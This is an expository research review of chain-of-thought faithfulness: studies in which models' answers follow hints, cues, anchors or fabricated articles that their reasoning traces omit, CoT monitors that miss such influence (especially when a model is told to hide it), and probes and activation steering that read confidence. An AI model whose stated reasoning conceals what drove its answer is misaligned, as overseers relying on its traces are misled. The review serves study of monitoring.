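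## Changing the evidence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it

To test disclosure, researchers change one thing in the prompt, measure how much the answer changes and check whether the trace mentions what they changed. For the highway item, they could collect 50 answers to a prompt that says an earlier respondent answered 90, and another 50 to the same prompt without that remark. If the average is clearly higher with the remark, the remark affected the answers, and a trace must mention the earlier respondent to disclose that effect.

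### Hints in multiple-choice questions

*Lie to Me* traces this design to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers followed these features, but their reasoning did not mention them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

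*Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 open models. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to that option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model acknowledged in its trace that it had relied on the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across models, it was 79% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% for those citing a professor's opinion, and 36% for those telling the model it had chosen this option before.

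These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method searched for keywords and sent only the traces without a match to a panel of models. With this method, the rate for the professor's opinion was 97% instead of 54%, because any mention of the professor counted. With Sonnet as the judge, DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 75%, almost twice the earlier 39%, perhaps partly because the new hints were more explicit. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 88% of the traces but only 29% of the final answers, so a user who cannot see the trace would miss most acknowledgements.

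Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, distinguished between mentioning a cue and stating a decision to act on it. They gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, along with a cue that revealed the user's leanings. The cue was either a plain summary or raw text such as emails, and it arrived in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. Among answers that matched the user's leaning, every model stated a decision to act on the cue less often when it was raw text than when it was a summary, and less often when it came from a tool than from the user. The difference between cues from the user and cues from a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. This difference is relevant to forecasting systems, which often receive their evidence through tools.

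Some answers may have matched the cue by coincidence in the cases where the trace doesn't mention it. Between 43% and 58% of the answers matched the cue, depending on the condition. Each question appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue would also match it about half the time. Leaving the cue out of the trace would then not misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

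Models seem to mention a cue more often when using it requires more reasoning. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) describes experiments in which models had to decode a hint, for example by solving an arithmetic problem. They tended to write out the decoding even when they could have done it without writing out the steps. The remark that someone answered 90 needs no decoding, so this result gives little reason to expect that a model would mention it.

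### What a graded answer adds

An influence on a model shows up in its multiple-choice answer only if it changes the choice. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a test based on changed answers would count a shift in an option's probability from 49% to 51% but not one from 1% to 49%.

When the answer is itself a probability, researchers can see the size and direction of the shift. They can test whether a detail that moved the estimate by 20 points gets more discussion in the traces than one that moved it by 2. They can also find cases where the earlier respondent's 90 appears in the trace as a reason for caution, but the estimate rises. But chance variation between runs can look like a small shift.

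*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) addresses this problem for ratings from 1 to 10. Seven reasoning models rated essays, job applicants, medical cases and creative writing. Some prompts contained an irrelevant detail, such as a poet being vegan or a patient mentioning that Mercury was in retrograde. Duzan and Stickland kept only details that moved the average rating by at least half a point and passed a strict significance test. GPT-5 then read each trace, knowing which detail to look for, and judged whether that detail had influenced the rating.

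Duzan and Stickland ran the same test on everyday choices, difficult exam questions and programming tasks. In a second version of each task, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. GPT-5 detected 60% to 94% of the shifts in that version, because the instruction usually appeared in the trace. When the detail was only a passing remark, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task and 11 points lower in a third. Ratings with a passing remark scored 0.49 on a summary measure of monitoring, which they compare with about 0.7 to 0.8 for a broad earlier set of tests.

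Even a well-established shift in the average rating does not show which runs the detail affected. If adding the detail raises the average from 7.0 to 7.5, it may have turned half of the 7s into 8s and left the other half unchanged. A monitor that found the detail mentioned in half the traces could then have found every run in which it influenced the rating.

### Correlating mentions with shifts

If researchers count only how often a model mentions influential details, it can get a perfect score by repeating the whole prompt. Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that also takes account of details that had little effect. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into short texts and recorded how far each word moved the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentioned it. To measure the movement, they used the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the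 absolute changes in the probabilities of all the labels:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p − q|

In one example from Siegel and colleagues, Llama 2 70B judged whether a text about four horses pulling a carriage implied that the horses were scrawny. Inserting the word "joyous" before "horses" moved the probabilities by 0.7, and the new explanation mentioned that the horses were joyous. Siegel and colleagues then calculated, over many insertions, the correlation between how much the probabilities moved and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. The correlation is positive if explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

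The table shows results for Llama 2 70B when it wrote its explanation before answering.

| Task | Answer-changing words the explanation left out | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 37% | 0.30 |
| Five-option commonsense questions | 29% | 0.04 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense | 69% | 0.24 |

The results for the commonsense questions look best in the first column and worst in the second. The explanations for these questions repeated much of the question, so they mentioned influential and unimportant words about equally often.

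For a probability judgment, the absolute change in the average estimate can replace the total variation distance. Suppose four details added to the highway prompt shift the estimate by 1, 3, 9 and 11 points. If the trace mentions only the last two, the correlation between shift and mention is 0.97. If it mentions only the first and last, the correlation is zero, even though the last is the most influential detail. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's anchoring study would also have scored near zero, since they reported moderate reliance on the anchor whether or not it had influenced them.

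#### Rare influences and long explanations

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, found a weakness in the correlation. They simplified the measure by recording only whether a word changed the answer, which explained 92% of the variation in the original measure. Let m₁ be the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention, m₀ the share of other words that they mention, and k the number of answer-changing words divided by the number of others. The simplified correlation is then

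φ = √k (m₁ − m₀) / √((k m₁ + m₀)(k(1 − m₁) + 1 − m₀))

Suppose explanations mention 80% of the answer-changing words and 20% of the others. If the two kinds are equally common, φ is 0.6. If there is only one answer-changing word for every hundred others, φ falls to 0.15, even though the explanations still mention the same share of each kind. The imbalance was nearly as large in one of the three tasks, where only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B. φ then favours short explanations, because mentioning unimportant words lowers it more than leaving out important ones does.

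Their alternative is to ask for explanations ranging from very concise to very comprehensive and plot m₁ against m₀ for each length. The area under the curve is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if they identify influential words perfectly, however rare those words are. Larger models scored higher within each family. But the tests used simple tasks in which a plausible explanation is usually also the true one, and the insertions were single adjectives and adverbs. A model that scores well on these tests might still fail to mention an earlier respondent's answer that influenced it.

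### Removing an article from a forecaster's prompt

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* applies the idea to real forecasting. An 8-billion-parameter version of the Eternis forecaster answered 354 questions with news articles in the prompt. The researchers removed one article at a time, making 1,303 removals in total. After each removal, they averaged the model's stated probability over three completions and compared it with the average over three completions of the full prompt.

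The researchers measured how similar the text of the three original traces was to one another, then subtracted how similar it was to the text of traces written without the article. The first measurement allows for random sampling, so a positive result means that removing the article changed the text more than sampling usually does.

Changes in the forecast and the text had a Spearman correlation of only 0.215. The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the text showed no change beyond sampling noise, which the researchers call stealth influence. In these cases, an internal probe usually shifted in the same direction as the forecast.

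#### Chance differences between averages of three

Three completions are very few for a threshold of 0.05. If the stated probability has a standard deviation of σ between runs, the difference between two averages of three completions has a standard deviation of σ√(1/3 + 1/3), or about 0.82σ. The table shows how often this difference would exceed 0.05 if removing the article had no effect, assuming a normal distribution.

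| Standard deviation between runs | Differences above 0.05 by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 22% |
| 0.07 | 38% |
| 0.10 | 54% |

In the experiment, 35% of the removals crossed the threshold. Sampling variation with a standard deviation of just under 0.07 would produce that share by chance alone. The researchers expected the shifts to be distinguishable from sampling variation, but they report no test of this.

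Another forecasting study suggests that variation of this size is realistic. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter forecaster twice on the same questions. Its probabilities differed by 0.06 on average, even though each was the median of five samples. Their system also wrote new search queries and article summaries each time, which adds variation that a fixed prompt does not have. Since the model is different too, the figure may not apply to the Eternis forecaster.

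The removals for a question are also not independent of one another, because they are all compared with the same three original completions. If those completions happen to give an unusually high average forecast, several removals can appear to lower it.

#### What text similarity misses

The similarity score averages two measures, one for shared words and one for matching sequences of characters. The first is the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. "Traffic was probably much worse" and "traffic was probably not worse" share four of six words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.67 although they mean opposite things. "Cars were likely moving slower than normal" supports the same conclusion as the first sentence but shares no words with it, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.

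A single sentence about the removed article also makes up little of a long trace, so its disappearance would hardly change the score, even though it could explain a large change in the forecast. A positive score does not prove disclosure, because about half of the scores would be above zero by chance even if removals never affected the text.

Random errors in both measures also weaken the correlation between them. If chance accounts for half the variation in each, a true correlation of 0.43 would appear as about 0.215. The stated probability is the model's confidence in whichever answer it gives, so it can stay the same when the model switches answers. The trace would then change a great deal, but the recorded shift would be zero.

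The 23% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often evidence influences a forecast without being mentioned in the reasoning. With 50 completions per prompt, a shift of 0.05 would be easy to detect. The researchers also recorded whether the original traces cite the article, which would be a better measure than the text similarity their main result relies on.

### Adding a misleading article

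The same researchers added one fabricated article to the prompt for each of 489 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the articles and judged whether each trace cited the article and whether it accepted its claims.

| | Trace mentions the article | Trace does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast follows the article | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Forecast resists the article | 14.7% | 1.6% |

The article often misled the model, but the model usually cited it. The researchers counted a question as a mention if any of its three completions cited the article, which could hide completions that didn't. But when they counted each completion separately, only 3.8% of those that followed the article failed to mention it.

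Adding an article and removing it involve the same two prompts, one with the article and one without. The experiments differ in which trace the researchers examined and how. A judge can look for an inserted article in the trace, but the trace produced after a removal cannot cite the missing article, so researchers have to infer its role from how the text changed. The results therefore don't by themselves show that models disclose added evidence but not missing evidence.

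The articles differ too. Each fabricated article argued for a particular wrong answer, which made it worth discussing. A real article may repeat information from other articles in the prompt or add only background. The rates also have different denominators, since the 23% is a share of removals with a large shift, while the 12 silent insertions are 2.9% of the questions on which the forecast followed the article. The researchers warn against comparing the rates directly. A fairer comparison would use the same real articles throughout and have a judge check whether the traces written with each article mention it.

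For the highway item, the insertion result suggests that a model would probably mention a conspicuous report that the road had reopened. It is less clear whether the model would mention a passing remark, because Duzan and Stickland's monitor often failed to find such remarks in the traces.

### Knowledge the model should ignore

A forecast can also depend on knowledge that is not in the prompt. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested nine models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and instructed them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest knowledge cutoff among the models, so the models had probably seen the outcomes in training. About 276 others had resolved after the latest cutoff.

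Without the instruction, the models' Brier scores were much better on the earlier questions. If the instruction had worked, this advantage should have disappeared, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data covers major political events heavily.

The researchers also had the models reason step by step and checked the traces for references to later events. The table compares three reasoning models with the other six. A larger gap in the Brier score means a larger remaining advantage on the earlier questions.

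| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Traces without references to later events | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Logically consistent traces | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| Gap when answering directly | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Gap when reasoning step by step | 0.097 | 0.067 |

GPT-4o checked the traces. In a sample of 36, its judgments about later events agreed well with people's (kappa = 0.86), so errors in its checking are unlikely to explain why so many traces passed the check.

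The difference between the two groups is much less clear than the finding that clean traces and leaked knowledge occur together in both. The reasoning models' traces were only slightly cleaner, and the "other" group includes two gpt-oss models, which also write reasoning before they answer. With so few models, the larger gap could reflect how much each one has memorized rather than how it was trained to reason.

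#### Whether the later questions were harder

The models might also have done worse on the later questions because those were harder to forecast. The researchers give three replies.

GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.204 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 0.136 (lower is better) on questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's knowledge ended but before DeepSeek's did. DeepSeek scored slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions whose outcomes neither model could know, so it was not the better forecaster in general. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, which general changes in question difficulty would not explain.

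Finally, they looked at forecasts that Metaculus users had made in the first two weeks of each question. These scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. The paper compares this with a difference of 0.13 for the models, which seems too large because their score of 0.11 on the earlier questions matches the one reported for models without the instruction. But the gaps in the table above are still at least about six times the human one. Together, these replies make a strong case that most of the gap comes from knowledge of the outcomes.

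#### Why the traces look clean

The scores show leakage across many questions but can't identify it in a single forecast. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Its trace described such ceasefires as rare and gave 10% to 20% as a rough starting point. The final forecast may be lower because of leaked information that no ceasefire had happened, or because the model adjusted the starting point for ordinary reasons.

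The instruction itself probably makes models less likely to mention a later event, since doing so would visibly break the rule. Duzan and Stickland found a similar effect in everyday choices, where an instruction could keep a factor out of the trace without removing its influence. When they told models to base their analysis on practical factors, irrelevant details still influenced the choices, but the monitor's detection rate fell from 16% to 5%.

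The highway item has no outcome that could leak, but a model may have seen other probability items in training. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), which reuses the COPA items in ProbCOPA, cautions that because COPA is public, there is no guarantee that answers are free of memorization. A model might have memorized which alternative COPA marks as more plausible and give it a higher probability, while the trace mentions only droughts and crops.

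### Irrelevant numbers

In an anchoring experiment, the added information is a number that should not matter. The usual measure is how far the estimate moves relative to the anchor:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If a model estimates 62 after seeing an anchor of 20, and 80 after seeing an anchor of 80, the index is 18/60, or 0.3. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimate moved as far as the anchor did.

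*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested anchoring in seven models, four of them reasoning models. All seven chose from numbered options in five business scenarios, with and without an anchor, ten times each. The anchor pulled the average choice towards itself in every model. The average pull was 0.163 of the scale, or about 1.6 steps on a scale with 11 options.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring, but the experiment varied the amount of reasoning less than intended. Claude Haiku 4.5 used between 0 and about 600 reasoning tokens on average, depending on the limit. GPT-5.1 used nearly the same number at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded their limits. The experiment also had only five anchoring scenarios, so a modest benefit from more reasoning could have gone undetected.

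Kraishan does not report how often the traces mentioned the anchor, and there seems to be no published count for reasoning models. In one part of the experiment, the models were instructed to restate every number before answering, and the pull fell by 0.015 on average, or about a tenth. It fell in all five scenarios but in only five of the seven models, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Even if the reduction is real, most of the pull remained after the models had written the anchor down, so a trace that mentions an anchor may still end in an estimate that the anchor has moved.

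A model can show anchoring without writing a chain of thought. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a test in which Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, chose a sentence for shoplifting. The prompt began with the total of two dice, and changing this total changed the average sentence.

Whether a model should use an anchor depends on what other information it has. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b had a median index of exactly 0 for known facts but between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities. For an invented quantity, the anchor is the only information in the prompt, so following it may be sensible. The highway item falls between these two cases because the model has a lot of information about traffic but no stored figure for this accident.

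*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* tests whether a model uses a number sensibly or is merely pulled toward it. The same high and low numbers appear once as the output of a random-number generator and once as figures from a reliable source. The difference between the indices for these two conditions shows how well the model distinguishes the sources.

With a reasoning model, researchers could extend this design by recording whether each trace uses the random number as evidence, dismisses it or only repeats it. Checking only for a mention would not be enough, because the prompt first asks whether the true value is higher or lower than the random number, so almost any trace will mention it. A trace would most clearly fail to disclose the number's influence if it described the number as irrelevant but the estimate still moved as far as it did for the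 reliable source.

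## Reading the number from the model's internal activations

If an irrelevant number moves a model's estimate even though the trace dismisses it, the number must have affected the answer through calculations the trace does not describe. With an open-weight model, researchers can record and alter those calculations while the model runs. They can also look for the estimate inside the network before the model writes it.

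### Activations, layers and positions

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, then updates the vectors in a series of layers. These vectors are among the model's activations. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, has 62 layers, so the word "accident" in the highway item has a different vector after each one.

In every layer, a step called *attention* copies information only from earlier tokens to later ones. A second step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token. If a prompt ends with "Probability:", the vector at the colon determines the first digit of the answer.

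A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector x:

estimate = w · x + b

Researchers could build a probe for probability judgments by recording activations from many traces whose final numbers they know. They would fit the weights w and the constant b on some of the traces and test the probe on the rest. If the probe predicts the numbers well, the activations at that position and layer contain information about them.

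The model may still not use that information. Suppose a probe reads the vector at the end of the tow-truck sentence and predicts 80. The model might have formed an estimate by then, or the probe might have learned that items about traffic usually end near 80. To find out whether the model uses information in the vector, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the answer changes.

*Steering* adds a chosen vector to the model's activations, while *patching* replaces activations with ones from another run. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, illustrates patching with the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" makes the model much less likely to name Seattle. Researchers then restore the original activations piece by piece and measure how much of Seattle's probability returns. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*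 (2026) gives well-controlled interventions more weight than evidence from probes alone.

### When a model works out its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used these methods to study answer confidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They compared two accounts of when a model evaluates its answer. In the *just-in-time* account, it does so only when someone asks for a confidence rating. In the *cached retrieval* account, it does so earlier, stores the result and retrieves it on request.

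Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions. A second prompt then showed it each question with its own answer, followed by a line break and instructions to rate the answer on a scale from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The instructions ruled out reasoning, so Gemma wrote no trace before the rating.

The line break comes before the request for a rating, and attention only copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the line break cannot contain anything about the request. If changing a confidence signal there changes the rating, the model must have computed the signal before it read the request.

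The table shows where four interventions had an effect. None of them had a comparable effect at the control position, the token just after the line break.

| Intervention | Line break after the answer | Final colon before the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest at layers 21–25 | Strongest at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Partial recovery, best at layer 25 | Nearly complete recovery, after layer 30 |
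| Noising | Partial disruption, most at layer 25 | Partial disruption, after layer 30 |
| Swapping | Shift towards the other question's rating, most at layer 26 | The same shift at later layers |

#### Steering and patching

To find a direction for steering, the researchers took the average activations for the 25 questions with the highest ratings and subtracted the average for the 25 with the lowest. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction could not be separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding the direction at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. Steering at the colon just before the answer, where the model begins to produce it, had no effect.

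For patching, they replaced the vectors for the answer's words with averages from other questions, which made the ratings fall to the lowest class. They then restored one original vector at one layer and calculated

recovery = (patched rating − corrupted rating) / (original rating − corrupted rating)

At layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. If a rating had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, this would raise it to about 0.27. Restoring the control token recovered nothing. Kumaran and colleagues expected only partial recovery at the line break, because the corrupted answer still affected the other positions.

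#### Noising and swapping

Patching tests whether a vector is enough to restore the confidence, while noising tests whether it is necessary. To noise it, the researchers replaced the vector with an average over 50 questions with high ratings and 50 with low ones, which removed the information specific to the current question. This only partly disrupted the ratings, so the model must also have had other ways of producing them.

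The researchers tested whether the line break held an evaluation of the answer or the answer's content by swapping the line break's vector between questions with low and high ratings. Each question's rating moved towards the other's. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, which served as a baseline for the disruption caused by inserting any vector from another question.

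#### Blocking attention

Finally, the researchers prevented some positions from reading others. They used a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

Blocking the final colon's direct access to the question or answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking its access to the control token. Blocking its access to the line break changed up to about 21%, with the largest effect at layers 30–36. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect at layers 22–28. The order of the layers suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

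These results rule out the simplest version of the just-in-time account, in which the model evaluates the question and answer entirely at the final colon. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that they rule out the account in general, but the results from the longer prompt, with the ten verbal ratings, leave room for some later evaluation. When the researchers stopped every later token from attending to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 40% still changed. Some tokens after the line break therefore seem to attend to the answer too, and most of them belong to the request for a rating. The researchers describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway, not the only one.

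The second prompt also begins by introducing a question and an answer that the model gave earlier, which may encourage the model to evaluate the answer while reading it. The experiment shows that the model can evaluate an answer before being asked to, but it is less clear that the model makes the same evaluation whenever it answers a question.

### What token probabilities leave unexplained

A model's confidence in an answer can differ from the probability of the words it uses to give that answer. For example, a model asked to name a president may be sure of the answer but divide its probability between "Kennedy" and "John F. Kennedy", so neither wording is very probable even though both are right.

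Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways, including their average, minimum and variance. They then measured R², the share of the variation in Gemma's ratings that different sets of information could predict. The additional share from the activations is

R²(activations and token probabilities) − R²(token probabilities)

The six summaries together explained 10% of the variation, and the vector at the line break explained a further 38% at layer 40. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than those token probabilities. That isn't necessarily an advantage, since the average log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence did.

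The 38% comes from a probe, so it doesn't show that the model uses all of this information. The figure peaks well after layers 21–25, where steering the line break worked best. Probes could also read confidence at control positions where steering did nothing. The six summaries cover only the tokens that Gemma wrote and leave out how the remaining probability was spread over other answers, which might also explain some of the variation.

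### The same tests in other models

The researchers repeated the steering, patching, noising and swapping experiments in Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers. The pattern was similar, although steering had a weaker effect. It also held in Gemma with ratings from 0 to 100, and largely held with mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

The test most relevant to written reasoning used Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model with 40 layers. For each trivia question, the model wrote a trace and an answer. The researchers then gave both back to the model and asked for a rating without further reasoning. The line break now came after the trace and answer.

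Patching and swapping at the line break again affected the ratings, but noising did not. This is probably because the final colon could still get information about confidence from the trace when the line break no longer held it. Probes could read confidence more easily as the trace went on, and by its last token about as easily as at the line break. The test had limited room to detect changes, because Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain".

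These results suggest that an evaluation of the answer can build up while a model reasons. But Magistral was judging an answer already in the prompt. If a model answers the highway item with 80, that number is itself the answer, so the model has no earlier answer to evaluate. The cached retrieval account does not explain how the model reaches 80.

### Probes of a forecaster's correctness

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes probes trained to predict whether a forecaster's answer would turn out to be right. The main comparison uses the expected calibration error (ECE), the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy that Mei and colleagues also used. For N forecasts, it is

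ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here n is the number of forecasts in each confidence group. Suppose a model gives ten forecasts a confidence of 0.9 and six are right, then gives another ten a confidence of 0.6 and five are right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2.

The table shows the ECE (lower is better) and the area under the ROC curve (higher is better), which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

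| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | Area, stated | Area, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes were much better calibrated, but they had the advantage of being trained on thousands of answers with known outcomes, while the stated confidences were used without any correction. In the example above, replacing every 0.9 with 0.6 and every 0.6 with 0.5 would reduce the ECE from 0.2 to 0 without reading any activations. A similar correction might have been enough for the Eternis forecaster, since its stated confidence already separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did. In a separate test on mathematics problems, correcting the stated confidence of a version of Qwen3-8B trained for calibration gave a lower ECE (0.125)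 than using a probe (0.143).

The evidence that activations contain extra information is strongest for GLM-4.5-Air. Its probe still separated right and wrong answers better after the researchers excluded traces that revealed a probability before the end. For GLM-4.7-Flash, many traces contained a draft of the answer, and without those traces the probe's advantage was smaller and no longer statistically clear.

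Other comparisons also find modest gains. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to signals from the output raised the area under the curve by 0.002 to 0.060. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than simple features of the prompt did.

#### When the forecast moves and the trace does not

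The same researchers tested whether a probe's output changed with the forecast when they removed an article from the prompt or added a fabricated one. Across 1,792 such changes to the Eternis forecaster's prompts, the sizes of the shifts in the probe's output and the forecast had a correlation of 0.565. The text of the trace had followed the forecast less closely, with a correlation of 0.215.

The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers both removals and insertions, while the second covers only removals. The probe also gives a number, whereas the text-similarity measure mostly compares wording. It would have been fairer to compare the probe with a reader who estimated confidence from each trace.

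The probe moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107 cases of stealth influence, where the forecast changed but the text apparently did not. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the probe was detecting something related to the forecast. But chance differences between runs could produce some of this agreement. If one run happens to produce a safer answer, both the stated confidence and the probe's estimate may rise, whether or not the article had any effect. Comparing the probe with the forecast from a different run of the same prompt would reduce this problem.

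The researchers call the probe a lie detector, which suggests that the trace conceals something, but comparing wording cannot establish that. The probe also shows only that its estimate changed, not which article changed it.

### Whether a correctness probe reads the forecast

A correctness probe estimates how often answers with similar activations are right, which is different from the number the model is about to state. The forecasting probes may get much of their information from how easy the question is. The Eternis forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles in its prompt contained the correct answer, but only 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. A probe that detected whether the articles supplied a clear answer could therefore predict correctness well without reading any forecast from the activations. Consistent with this, probes at the end of the prompt already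 separated right from wrong answers about as well as the stated confidence did later.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained separate probes for accuracy and stated confidence in versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Both probes worked in the Qwen model, but the similarity between their weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

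Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents correctness and stated confidence separately, which is a good reason not to treat a correctness probe as a reading of stated confidence. But the two estimates can still be correlated even if the probes' weights are at right angles, because the activations may tend to vary in both directions together.

Steering Mistral-7B along the confidence direction raised its average stated confidence on a set of trivia questions from 34.5% to 94.5%. In that test, the models rated their confidence without solving the questions. When the Qwen model solved a question and rated its confidence in the same response, its directions for accuracy and confidence became strongly opposed. A probe built from activations recorded without reasoning may therefore work differently once the model reasons.

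Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of two small models that raise stated confidence. They measured the difference between the models' scores for high numbers, such as 80 and 90, and low ones, such as 10 and 20. For wrong answers that the models had rated too highly, removing a small set of connections reduced this difference by 74% to 79%. This is causal evidence about how the models produce a number, but only for confidence in an answer already in the prompt.

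Steering those parts also reduced the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.570 to 0.020 on one set of questions, but its ratings may still have been uninformative about individual answers. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, and the steered model's Brier score was 0.161. Slightly weaker steering gave a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146.

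A number decoded from activations can also be more accurate than the number the model writes. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found this for economic and other statistics, using a linear model fitted to activations and a few dozen known values. To learn what a model was about to state, researchers should train the probe on the numbers the model states instead of the correct values. For the highway item, the probe should predict the model's answer of 80, preferably across many traces of the same item so that the topic alone does not predict the number.

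### A sum and the model's account of it

Researchers can use simple addition to compare a network's internal calculation directly with the model's description of it. In the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They represented the model's activations with features that people can interpret more easily, then followed how those features contributed to the answer.

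The model used parallel paths. One roughly estimated the sum, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these were enough, because if the estimate places the sum somewhere from 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

When asked how it had reached 95, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in schools. This method is correct, but the network had not used it. Like the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, the model gave a plausible but inaccurate explanation.

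Claude gave the explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. If Claude had written out the carrying first, those words would have become input, and the network might have used them to produce the 95. The case is therefore stronger evidence against explanations written afterwards than against traces. The task also has a standard method that researchers can look for in the network, whereas no standard calculation leads from a highway accident to 80.

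### How an event likelihood forms during a trace

Some studies of other tasks come closer to showing how a network combines evidence. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) had ordinary language models read sequences generated by simple random processes, and used probes to recover the probabilities of the processes' hidden states. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) went further and changed the belief represented in small models built for the experiment. This shifted two related predictions together, as Bayes' rule requires.

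In a larger model, the link between belief and choice was weaker. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Gemma-2 9B trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant. The model was shown which flights a traveller chose over several rounds and recommended the next one. Probes could read its beliefs about the traveller's preferences, most clearly from layers 15–25 onwards. Inserting a different belief changed the recommendations to some extent, but the effect could not be traced to any single layer or token. The task also had a known correct belief and did not involve a long reasoning trace.

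In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with a key and a locked door, and forced it to choose a move at many points in each reasoning trace. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median case, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through.

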